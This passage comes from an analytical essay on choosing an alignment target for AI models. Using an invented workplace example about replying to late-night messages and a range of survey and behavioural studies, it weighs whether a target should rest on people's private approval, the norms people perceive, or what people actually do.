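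The blocking rule has the opposite problem. On 52 of the 319 prompts, it accepted a reply that fewer than half of the voters approved of. A modified rule divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by n, and it never accepts an option that lacks majority approval. Under the modified rule, 21 people who reject a reply and rank it last can block it against 79 who accept it, since 21/79 is just over a quarter. Blocking protects only minorities who are in the sample and agree on what they can't accept. It also requires people to rank alternatives, which most attitude surveys don't ask them to do.

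People may approve of something for others but not for themselves, or the reverse. The European Social Survey asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and also whether the respondent would be ashamed if a close family member were gay. Someone could agree with both statements, so a developer measuring that person's "approval of homosexuality" would get a different answer from each. A developer can handle this by choosing the question that fits the model's task. If an assistant will advise any employee who asks, its developer needs to know what people think employees in general should do.

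Public-input projects can have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behavior in isolation, for example by considering erotica but not children's safety. An adult who would like a franker chatbot may not approve of one for everyone. A survey could ask about the general rule instead, but respondents would need more time and information to give a considered answer.

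### Whose approval counts

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that much of the data developers use to train models on human preferences comes from a very small pool of people, sometimes their own employees. Two projects have tried to widen the pool. PRISM, which began at the University of Oxford, recruited people from underrepresented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset drew on participants in five countries.

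*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examines whose views current models match. It compares ten models with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model 47 questions on values and opinions, 20 times each in English, and took the most common answer to each question. They dropped eight questions that not every model answered. They then scored how well each respondent matched each model, using a partial-credit formula like that of Kabir and colleagues, except that it divides by the full number of answer options.

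The average match ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 across models. These averages are a poor guide to which model is best, because a model can score well by choosing answers near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 scores at least 0.55 with everyone, while one that answers 0 can score as low as 0.09. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the midpoint.

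Comparisons between groups are more useful. The models more closely matched people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The gap between the most and least financially comfortable households was 0.0385, and the gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051. Among countries, the models matched Sweden best and Bulgaria worst, with a gap of 0.0896, or about one step on an 11-point scale. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the religious gap may partly reflect questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either support equal rights or decline to answer. Some groups also choose extreme answers more readily than others, which may contribute to the gaps but does not explain the main pattern.

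A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual matches, depending on the model. Country and 15 personal characteristics together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

The models had no instructions to represent any country, so the study shows whose answers their default behavior resembles. It doesn't show that a model trained to match approval would favor the rich. If anything, it supports asking individuals what they approve of, since nobody could have found these gaps in a national average. But the data don't determine how to correct the gaps. Wightman and colleagues didn't weight countries by population because they wanted to keep large countries from driving the results, whereas an ordinary vote would give those countries more influence. Some of the 47 questions also aren't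 about approval. One asks how likely it is that large numbers of people will limit their energy use, which is a prediction about others.

Yao and colleagues found similar variety within countries in Asia. On a questionnaire about basic values, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. They also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing respondents. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what they believed themselves. A developer who fills gaps in an approval survey with simulated respondents may therefore be adding what people think others approve of without realizing it.

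### Abstract approval and concrete cases

Nearly everyone approves of truthfulness, but that doesn't settle whether to tell a dying relative the full prognosis. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, concludes that values like truthfulness look universal even though people have different ideas about what counts as knowledge. If approval of general values doesn't show what people would approve of in particular situations, a target built from it won't determine what a model should say in most conversations.

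Yao and colleagues built the Re3Culture dataset partly to test this. They recruited more than 700 people with lasting ties to China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore, with at least 150 for each country. Participants completed Hofstede's questionnaire and a 21-item version of Schwartz's portraits. They also wrote principles about how people in their culture are expected to behave, on topics such as family or work.

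Participants then answered concrete questions drawn from real chatbot conversations and existing datasets. A language model had removed questions that had purely factual answers or described contrived situations. Participants could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. For each question, they chose the values that mattered, ranked them, wrote a response guided by the ranking, and listed what a response should avoid. The dataset covers more than 6,000 of these questions.

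The researchers then checked whether the portraits predicted the rankings. The portraits score each participant on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction (roughly, independence). A language model sorted the values that participants had chosen for each concrete question into the same ten categories. If an employee scores higher on self-direction than on conformity but puts conformity first when deciding whether to answer the boss at night, that pair of values counts as a miss. Participants' own portraits predicted about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The portraits of people with very different values did worse, so a person's portrait does contain some information about their decisions, but very little.

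The ranking of values also changed with the topic. On average across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but far less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

The 53% probably understates how well general values predict ordinary decisions, because the researchers chose questions on which values conflict, and sorting everything into ten categories loses detail. Many survey questions about approval are also less abstract than the portraits, because they ask whether a specific act, such as avoiding a fare, is justifiable. The study didn't test how well answers to such questions carry over to particular cases, and the questions still leave out circumstances that might change the answer, such as whether the passenger has any money.

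A defender can accept this objection to asking about approval in the abstract and ask people about concrete cases instead. But it is hard to decide what to ask. Developers often have people choose between two replies, which reveals little about their values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons that 200 PRISM users gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even among the pairs of replies that differed most in values, only 10.4% of the feedback mentioned values.

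A person's final answer can be just as uninformative. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy, and the second about social harm and public order. They might well disagree about a true report that could start a panic.

Yao and colleagues therefore propose asking people to state and rank their priorities for each situation. A language model judged 95.3% of the written responses consistent with the values participants had chosen, which is unsurprising because participants were told to follow their own rankings. A better test was to swap the top two values and leave the response unchanged. The share of responses that clearly followed the order of the ranking then fell from 34.9% to 12.5%. The order therefore carries information, but in most cases the judge could not recover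 it from the response alone, which is a reason to ask people for it.

Stated priorities were most alike among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic. A developer might reuse Koreans' answers about one workplace dilemma for another, but would need new answers about family or religion. Collecting them is expensive. An hour of one participant's time, including recruitment and management, cost about $15 in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore.

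## The case for following what people believe others do and approve of

An employee who ignores the boss's message at 10 p.m. has to face the boss and colleagues the next morning. Their reaction depends largely on what people in that workplace expect of one another, and knowing that only 30% of adults approve of night-time replies would do little to prepare the employee for it. People who favor perceived norms as the alignment target argue that a culture consists largely of such expectations, so training a model only on private opinions leaves out much of the culture. Spelling also depends on what others expect. Even if most English speakers privately preferred "thru", a dictionary that recommended it would serve someone writing a job application badly.

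### When a norm exists

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes this argument precise. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she names four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a social norm to exist. Enough people in the population must

1. know that the rule exists and applies to this type of situation (contingency), and
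2. prefer to follow it (conditional preference), provided that
3. they expect enough other people to follow it (empirical expectations), and
4. they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations).

None of these conditions requires anyone to approve of the rule. Suppose an employee in the night-messages country dislikes late-night replies but doesn't want to look lazy. She would rather wait until morning unless she thinks that at least 60% of staff reply at night and at least half of adults approve. Like the average respondent, she guesses that 80% reply and 65% approve, so she replies. Even if most people in the country were like her, staff would still feel bound to answer the boss at night.

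The invented figures imply that some people are in her position. If staff hold the same views as other adults, at most 30 out of every 100 both approve and reply. Since 45 reply, at least 15 do so without approving.

The other 55 don't reply, but a norm can exist even where few people are seen following it, because Bicchieri's conditions concern what people would prefer given certain expectations. Her example is the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favor in return. They also hunted alone to avoid sharing. An observer would have seen little reciprocity, yet a norm of reciprocity explains what they did. Staff likewise give evidence of the norm when they turn off their phones at 9 p.m. so they can truthfully say they missed the message.

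The punishments for breaking a social norm are informal and range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. People who privately dislike a norm may still punish those who break it if they think everyone else supports it. What someone approves of can therefore be a poor guide to what they do. Bicchieri notes that where bribery is widespread and tolerated, knowing that someone condemns corruption isn't enough to predict whether she will pay a bribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Warner and DeFleur's 1969 study of discrimination, in which the main influence on people's behavior was what they believed society said they should do, not what they personally thought.

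The account also shows that a norm can be fragile when it depends on a false belief. The employee's threshold for practice is 60%, but the true figure is 45%. If she learned this, the norm would no longer bind her and she would stop replying.

### Culture as perceived consensus

Some cultural psychologists extend this reasoning from single norms to whole cultures. *Intersubjective Culture* (Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) proposes that researchers study the beliefs and values that members of a culture perceive to be widespread in it. This "intersubjective approach" assumes that these perceptions can differ from people's own values, that people sometimes act on the perceptions instead of their own values, and that doing so sustains the perceptions. In one survey the paper cites, most Japanese respondents expected other Japanese people to value interdependence more than independence, but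 when describing their own ideal selves, most expressed a stronger desire to be independent.

*Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Tam, Morris and colleagues, 2009) tested whether perceived consensus explains differences between countries better than personal values do. The first study reanalyzed data from 505 psychology students in Poland and the United States. The students imagined that a soft drink company had asked them to take part in a marketing survey. Half rated how likely they were to agree if they had always agreed to such requests in the past, and if they never had. The others rated how likely they were to agree if all their fellow students had agreed, and if none had. The difference between a student's two ratings measured how much the information mattered. Compared with Americans, Poles were influenced more by their peers and less by their own past conduct.

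The students also answered 13 pairs of questions about individualist and collectivist behavior, such as consulting one's family before an important decision. In each pair, they rated how often people in their country behave that way and how good or bad they themselves considered it. Higher scores on the seven-point scales mean more collectivism.

| Measure | Poles | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived collectivism (average) | 3.56 | 3.16 |
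| Personal collectivism (average) | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Correlation between perceived collectivism and peer influence | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between personal collectivism and peer influence | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two countries differed in perceived collectivism but not significantly in personal collectivism, and only perceived collectivism was related to how much peers mattered. Once Zou and colleagues accounted for perceived collectivism, the difference between the countries in how students responded to the two kinds of information fell from 0.16 to 0.10 (standardized coefficients) and was no longer statistically significant.

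These results favor perceived norms, with some qualifications. The questions about other people concern how often they do something, so they measure perceived practice, but Chiu and colleagues summarize the result as a difference in the values that Poles and Americans expect others to endorse. Both scales were also rather unreliable, the personal one more so, which would weaken its correlations. People also often rate themselves by comparison with those around them. If Poles and Americans judge their own collectivism against different local standards, their averages could match even though their values differ. Zou and colleagues discuss this problem but argue that the local standard may also guide what people do.

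Their fourth study comes closer to showing cause and effect. They asked 121 students in Hong Kong, who knew both Chinese and American culture well, to explain why a fish was swimming in front of a group of other fish. The cover letter came from Hong Kong University for some students and from Boston University for others. With the American letterhead, students who thought Americans attribute behavior to inner dispositions gave more weight to causes inside the fish (a standardized coefficient of 0.55). With the Hong Kong letterhead, their beliefs about Americans made almost no difference. The letterhead didn't significantly change the influence of their personal beliefs. This suggests that the same person can hold separate beliefs about what people in two cultures think and use the ones that suit the audience, though the study tested this only with explanations of a fish's behavior.

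Chiu and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, a survey of prospective voters' political attitudes in the 2004 US presidential election. Agreement with the attitudes that people saw as important to their party predicted how they voted, but agreement with the attitudes actually popular among its supporters did not.

The evidence favors perceived norms for only some kinds of behavior. Perceived values predict conformity and traditional behavior, while personal values predict helping others and acting on one's own initiative. In one study, Japanese participants stopped preferring to go along with the majority when researchers made clear that their choices would have no social consequences. This suggests that perceived norms matter more for replying to the boss, which the boss will see, than for reading work messages unobserved on a Sunday without answering. Gelfand and Harrington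 (2015), in *The Motivational Force of Descriptive Norms*, argue that perceived norms may matter most when people want to reduce uncertainty or threat, make a good impression, or deal with those who have power over them. An employee with an unanswered message from the boss may have all of these motives.

### Paying people to identify the norm

If a developer wants to follow perceived norms, it needs a way to measure them. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a procedure that many experimenters now use. It works as follows:

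1. Researchers describe a situation and a set of possible actions.
2. Each respondent rates every action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. Respondents know that researchers will pick one action at random and pay a bonus to those whose rating of it matches the most common one.
4. Researchers convert the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them. The action with the highest average counts as the norm.

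Suppose researchers apply this procedure to replying to the boss at night, and 10% of respondents rate it very inappropriate, 20% somewhat inappropriate, 45% somewhat appropriate and 25% very appropriate. The average is −0.10 − 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.23, so the reply counts as mildly appropriate. Respondents who chose "somewhat appropriate" earn the bonus.

The payment gives respondents a reason to set aside their own opinion, but it rewards them for matching the ratings of people who are also trying to match, not for discovering what others privately think. In the night-messages country, 70% of adults disapprove of late replies, but if most of them expect others to choose "somewhat appropriate", most will choose it too and be paid. The procedure can therefore confirm a shared misperception. This is a serious flaw if a developer wants to know what people approve of, but a much smaller one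 if the developer wants to know which rule people think is in force.

Economists often assume that people give up some money to avoid breaking such a rule. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, present a simple version. If c is how cooperatively a person acts, c* is the norm and x is the money the person keeps, then

utility = x − γ(c − c*)² when c is below c*, and x otherwise

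The number γ measures how much the person cares about following the norm. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide £10 and the other has no say. If the norm is to give £5 and γ is 0.25, giving nothing is worth 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 3.75, giving £5 is worth 5, and giving £3 is worth 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6. The player does best to give £3. The norm raises the gift from nothing to £3, even though the player doesn't fully follow it. The formula has no separate term for whether the player thinks equal division is right.

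The experimental evidence is less consistent. As Capraro and colleagues report, Krupka and Weber found that players were more generous when the game involved taking money from the other player instead of giving it, and that perceptions of what was appropriate explained the difference. Several other experiments did not find greater generosity in the taking version. There is wider agreement that the wording of instructions can change behavior by raising moral concerns.

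Niszczota and Antoniou used the procedure to test whether people apply the same norms to AI. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. About half rated a person's choices, and the rest rated those of a large language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But participants rated the model's choice less appropriate than the same choice by a person whenever the other player received £7 or less. On the scale from −1 to 1, the gap was largest for a gift of £4, at 0.209, and it was 0.196 even for an equal split.

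In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was for the second player in the ultimatum game to reject each offer, which would leave both players with nothing. Overall, they rated rejections by a model about as appropriate as rejections by a person. They rated rejecting a model's offer as more appropriate than rejecting a person's, but the difference was statistically significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. This is strange, because the researchers had expected more tolerance for rejecting a model's unfair offers, not its generous ones.

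The first experiment is probably the more useful one for a developer. It suggests that a survey about what people should do would identify the right action for an AI in this game but overestimate how well others would receive it. A developer who wants to follow perceived norms should therefore ask about AI's conduct directly. However, participants rated what they expected others to say, so the ratings don't show whether anyone personally minded a model dividing the money.

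### Appropriateness as a standard for AI

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, builds a general account of AI behavior on similar ideas. People act differently with friends, with family, and at the office. Likewise, jokes that suit a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service one. On this theory, people usually recognize what kind of situation they are in and do what someone like them does in it, rather than calculating which outcome they value most. Approval and disapproval from others maintain these patterns and sometimes change them. An AI should therefore meet the standards for its role and setting, and developers don't first have to find values that everyone shares.

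Bicchieri describes a similar process. People compare a new situation with ones they remember, and the comparison brings to mind a rule that they may follow without deliberating. This would explain why a letterhead could change how students judged a fish. It also suggests that a single national figure is a poor target for an assistant, since the same user may need different answers about a message from a boss and one from a friend.

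The theory supports perceived norms only indirectly, because it makes appropriateness depend on how people actually react, and people's beliefs about one another are only a clue to that. In the night-messages country, 55% of staff don't reply. If nothing happens to them, then under the theory ignoring the message is acceptable there, even though the average respondent thinks that 65% of adults approve of replying. A developer who adopted the theory would want to know what happened to employees who waited until morning.

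### Predicting a norm and endorsing it

The main objection to following perceived norms is that an AI might enforce a norm few people support. Zou and colleagues cite Kuran's claim that caste-based hiring has persisted in India partly because people overestimate how many others support caste values. A hiring tool that matched perceived approval would continue the practice on behalf of people who privately reject it. Since perceptions tend to lag behind private opinion, such errors would usually favor tradition.

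Defenders can reply that predicting a norm is different from endorsing it. Chiu and colleagues point out that a person can be competent in a culture by knowing its code in detail without identifying with the culture. Immigrants with this knowledge tend to adapt better to their new country. An assistant could likewise tell a user what to expect without saying it is right.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) provides evidence that people routinely make this distinction. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a diner who could return a tray or leave it on the table. Participants thought the diner was more likely to return it if there was a norm of doing so, whether or not the diner wanted to. They became less confident that the norm existed when the diner left the tray, and more confident again when an onlooker then asked the diner to take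 it back.

The same reasoning applies to late messages. Suppose a new employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her office has a norm of replying at night. She then sees a colleague ignore a message, which she thinks is 30% likely if the norm exists and 70% likely if it doesn't, so her estimate falls to 30%. The next day, someone criticizes the colleague for not replying. If she thinks that criticism is eight times as likely with the norm as without it, the odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, or about 77%. She has learned about the norm without judging whether it is good. In Tan and Ong's experiment, though, participants also thought that people were more likely to want to return a tray if the norm existed, so they didn't treat norms and desires as unrelated.

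The reply to the objection defends only predictions, such as "Your boss and colleagues may expect an answer." It does not defend "You should answer, because that is how things are done here," which endorses the norm, or "Most people here approve of answering," which is false in the country in the night-messages example. The prediction also has to be correct, which depends on why private and perceived approval differ.

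If the cause is preference falsification, the prediction will often be correct. Ross and Wang explain Kuran's theory as a trade-off between the satisfaction of speaking sincerely and the effect on one's reputation. Suppose a manager who dislikes late replies would gain 3 units of satisfaction from saying so but lose 5 units of reputation. She keeps praising late replies and, to show that she means it, may criticize an employee who ignores a message. The employee needs to know this, whatever the manager privately thinks. An assistant that relied on the 30% would leave him unprepared for the criticism.

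But such predictions can quickly go out of date. As more people speak up, the loss of reputation shrinks. Once it falls below 3 units, the manager speaks up too, which makes it easier for the next person. Ross and Wang regard sudden reversals as the characteristic sign of a norm that preference falsification supports, and give the turn against lunchtime drinking in business as an example. An assistant trained on last year's beliefs could keep warning users about criticism they would no longer face.

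Where there is only pluralistic ignorance, the prediction itself may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords were. An assistant that followed these estimates would tell a couple to expect half of landlords to refuse them. The couple might then pretend to be married or give up on a flat they could have had, and saying that the assistant was only predicting the norm would not excuse the error.

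Ross and Wang's account of student drinking suggests the same problem. Few students who overestimate their peers' drinking expect anyone to say publicly that regular binges are good. If so, when a student asks what will happen if she sticks to water, an assistant should probably answer that little will. Pluralistic ignorance also tends to fade slowly, so an assistant that repeats the overestimate could mislead people for years.

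A developer can't separate the two cases by comparing personal with perceived approval alone, because both can produce the same gap. It would also need to ask, for example, whether respondents have seen anyone criticized for breaking the rule or would criticize someone themselves. Many cases will be mixed. Some managers may pretend to like late replies while others only assume that everyone else likes them, so the same prediction would be right in one department and wrong in another.

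The reply also doesn't help when a model makes decisions instead of giving advice. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret their second experiment as showing that people don't object to machines enforcing norms on their behalf. But that experiment was about dividing money fairly, and participants might feel differently about a rule that most of them privately dislike. If a firm uses AI to score its staff on responsiveness, a low score for ignoring the 10 p.m. message is itself a punishment. Employees would then have good reason to reply at night, even if no manager ever minded waiting until morning.

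## The case for following what people actually do

In the night-messages example, 45% of the country's staff answer the boss after hours. The first argument for using this figure as the alignment target is that people's choices show what they will give up for something else they value. An employee who ignores a message may lose a promotion, and one who replies loses part of her evening, while a survey respondent loses nothing by saying that staff should ignore such messages. An employee might rate family and career as equally important in a questionnaire, but she has to choose between them when her boss writes at 10 p.m.

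Developers can also record what people do without asking them questions, which matters more as surveys get harder to run. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Align Via Actions*, note that response rates to the Pew Research Center's surveys fell from 43% in the 1990s to below 4% in 2024. These records can be very detailed. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbot replies. Adding these data to a model that predicts people's preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%.

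### From choices to preferences

Economists call the underlying method revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it as inferring preferences from observed choices. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee instead, an economist infers that she likes tea at least as much. If the shop had run out of coffee, her purchase wouldn't show which she prefers. The inference assumes that people choose what they want from the options open to them.

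A single choice can mislead an observer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Someone who saw only her refusal would conclude that she didn't want an apple, but someone who saw both choices could work out that she follows a rule against taking the last piece, which a developer interested in norms would want to know.

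Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference. An algorithm looks for a reward function (a score for each situation) that would make the observed actions sensible. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) propose that an AI could learn a community's values this way, much as a child learns by watching others. They had 190 White and 110 Latino US residents play a game in which two chefs make onion soup under a time limit. The participant's chef stood near the onions and could spend time passing some to a computer-controlled chef who had farther to walk.

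In the first round, Latino participants gave away about one onion for every four soups they delivered, and White participants about one for every seven. The reward function the algorithm learned from Latino players put a higher value on an onion left for the other chef. A question such as "How important is generosity to you?" would not measure this compromise between helping and winning. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round, and gender, age, race and politics together explained just 8% of the variation in sharing, so an AI that used the group average to predict an individual's behavior would often be wrong.

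People may also find it easier to choose than to explain their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of people's choices on 13 new pairs when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given their instructions. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the difficulty seems to lie in putting preferences into words.

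The advantage is small, and about a quarter of participants did better with instructions. The test also favors choices, because it scores both copies on predicting further choices. It can't show whether people were choosing what they wanted.

Choices can reveal influences that nobody thought to ask about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) used the PRISM data to compare what 1,396 people said mattered to them in a chatbot's reply with how they rated replies. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities in the survey. This does not establish whether people want longer replies or mistake length for quality.

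### Observed and self-reported conduct

Self-reported conduct lacks the main advantage of observed conduct, because telling an interviewer that one attends religious services every week is as easy as stating an opinion. If 60% of staff in the night-messages country said they reply at night, a developer who trained on their answers would misjudge the actual share by 15 percentage points.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks AI models prefer, cites evidence that the preferences people state differ systematically from what they actually choose. Because models might show the same difference, the researchers had the models perform the tasks they chose.

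Records have gaps too. A log may show that an employee sent a message at 10:05 p.m. but not that her colleague phoned the boss instead. A missing action is especially hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user copies a chatbot's reply only if the user likes it and bothers to copy it. Suppose 60% of users like a reply and 10% of those users copy it. Then 94% of all users don't copy it, and more than half of those (54 out of 94) liked it.

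### Learning opinions from advertisements

Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, tried to align models using behavioral data. They collected about 1.5 million advertisements by 122,636 advertisers from Meta's public Ad Library, which gives the age, gender and region of each ad's audience. They used these to build ALPHA50M, a dataset of more than 50 million training examples. They reason that people's actions are largely consistent with their opinions, so a model that learns which ads appeal to a group should also learn what the group thinks.

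They first adjusted for population, so that California wouldn't top every list just because so many people live there. A state with 2% of the population and 4% of an ad's audience would rank above a state with 12% of each. They then trained models to write ads for a given audience, predict which audience an ad suits best, adapt an ad from one group to another, and turn weak ads into stronger ones. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3, both from Meta. None trained on the opinion surveys used in the tests. On scales where 100 is best, the largest model scored as follows.

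| Test | Llama 2 chat model | After ALPHA50M |
|---|---|---|
| US opinion in Pew surveys | 85.08 | 86.65 |
| US opinion in the General Social Survey | 89.90 | 93.88 |
| Opinion across countries (GlobalOpinionQA) | 83.6 | 86.31 |
| Judgments about US culture | 69.70 | 73.87 |
| Judgments about Indian culture | 68.90 | 73.67 |
| Cultural descriptions from TikTok | 92.76 | 92.65 |

Most scores rose, but only slightly, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The training mix also included ordinary chatbot conversations and a second behavioral dataset, so the ads may not account for all of the improvement.

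It is also doubtful that the data record what people do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write about likes, shares and comments, but the audience figures show who saw an ad. Facebook (2021) defines the demographic figures as the distribution of people the ad reached. The documentation for Meta's *Ad Library API* defines the regional figures by where accounts were when the ad appeared. Advertisers choose a target audience and Meta's software selects who in that audience gets the ad, so people don't choose which ads they see.

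These decisions can skew an audience considerably. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads to audiences skewed by gender and race even when the targeting was neutral, partly because of its own predictions about who would find an ad relevant. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) covers more than 110,000 ads from 25 European Union countries. Other things equal, the male share of the audience was 6 percentage points higher for populist parties' ads. Adjusting for population does not remove any of this skew. ALPHA50M therefore partly measures what advertisers and software expect each group to like. This makes it closer to a guess about other people than to a record of what they do, although advertisers stand to lose money if the guess is wrong.

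Bhattacharyya and colleagues support their premise with correlations. Regions with similar ad audiences also tended to give similar answers to Pew's surveys (r = 0.87), as did age and gender groups (r = 0.65). But similarity between groups is weak evidence of how many people in them support something. Suppose 30% of people in one region approve of staff replying at night and 45% of staff do it, while in another region the figures are 32% and 47%. The regions are alike in both respects, but in each, the share who reply is 15 points above the share who approve.

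Clicks would be better evidence than views, but they wouldn't identify a norm either. Someone who clicks on an ad for an app that silences work messages is probably interested in the app. The click doesn't show whether she thinks it wrong for colleagues to reply at night, or what she expects them to think of her if she doesn't reply.

The study tests models against survey answers and against judgments or descriptions of culture. A model that correctly learned that 45% of staff reply would lose points on a survey in which 30% approve. The study therefore supports using behavioral data to estimate opinions, perhaps where surveys are scarce, but gives no reason to follow what people do when it conflicts with what they approve of.

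### When conduct is a poor guide

Common conduct need not be good. If most drivers speed, a model that matches them will recommend speeding. Defenders can reply that majorities also approve of bad things, and that developers can set the same outside limits whether a model follows approval or conduct. They can add that conduct shows more than how many people do something. The same drivers may slow down near schools, which shows that they value children's safety as well as arriving early. But a driver's speed alone won't reveal whether she believes she shouldn't be speeding.

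People also act under constraint. An employee who can't afford to lose her job may answer the boss without wanting to, so her reply doesn't show that she prefers working at night. What people in the same position do is still useful information if another employee asks an assistant for advice. But if the boss asks whether staff mind late messages, the 45% is misleading because it includes people who mind and reply only out of fear.

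People can also act on a mistaken belief about others, like the employee who replies only because she overestimates how many others do. Women's employment can likewise depend on how much support their families think it has. In the soup game, a computer-controlled chef shared onions with half of the participants in the second round. Those participants shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others barely changed. An AI that learned from the third round would infer more generous values from the same people than one that learned from the first. A developer who follows practice therefore also adopts some of the misperceptions that produced it. In the night-messages country, practice is at least closer to personal approval than either perceived norm is, but this may not be true elsewhere.

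Impulse creates a different problem. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. The guest's preferences are inconsistent because impulse and considered judgment favor different things. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered preference as the real one.

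Their model applies this to someone scrolling through posts or videos. Each item the user still wants is worth v on average and takes time worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. With probability p, however, an item triggers an impulse to continue whether or not the user has had enough. In the basic version of the model, the averages for a user who visits are:

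items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of items the user consumes after having had enough. It adds to engagement and subtracts from the user's benefit. With v = 2 and invented values for q and p, the results are:

| Wants more (q) | Impulse (p) | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
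| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

More tempting content can lengthen a session from 5 items to 9 while removing four-fifths of its value, whereas more satisfying content can lengthen it to 10 and double the value. A platform that sees only session length can't tell these changes apart. If p rose to 0.9 with q at 0.8, the net value would be −4, and a user who foresaw this would stay away.

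There is some evidence of this gap on real platforms. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed 806 Twitter users tweets picked by the site's engagement-based ranking, mixed with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. But users in the study wanted its picks only slightly more than the latest tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political picks less (by 0.18).

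Asking users also had drawbacks. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility between political camps fell, but mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side.

Records also tend to miss regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that in 0.018% of them, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as saying they regretted following Claude's advice. The researchers consider this a lower bound because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

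Those who favor following what people do can choose records that reflect considered judgment. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, that judgment decides whether a user visits the platform at all, so return visits are better evidence of it than long sessions. But return visits don't show how much a user benefits, since someone who gets a net value of 1 returns just as someone who gets 5 does. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest supplementing engagement data with small amounts of other information, which might include asking people.

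### Checking beliefs about what is common

Developers who decide that AI shouldn't follow what people actually do can still use records of behavior to check other figures. In the night-messages example, people guess on average that 80% of staff reply, but message logs would show that only 45% do. An assistant could then tell the worried employee that fewer than half of staff reply. Records could also correct the model's own estimates, since models tend to skew averages toward what people consider ideal.

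The record and the guess must cover the same people and the same act. If respondents guessed about all staff but the logs came only from banks, part of any gap might reflect differences between banks and other employers. With that precaution, records can also show changes that happen between waves of the World Values Survey.

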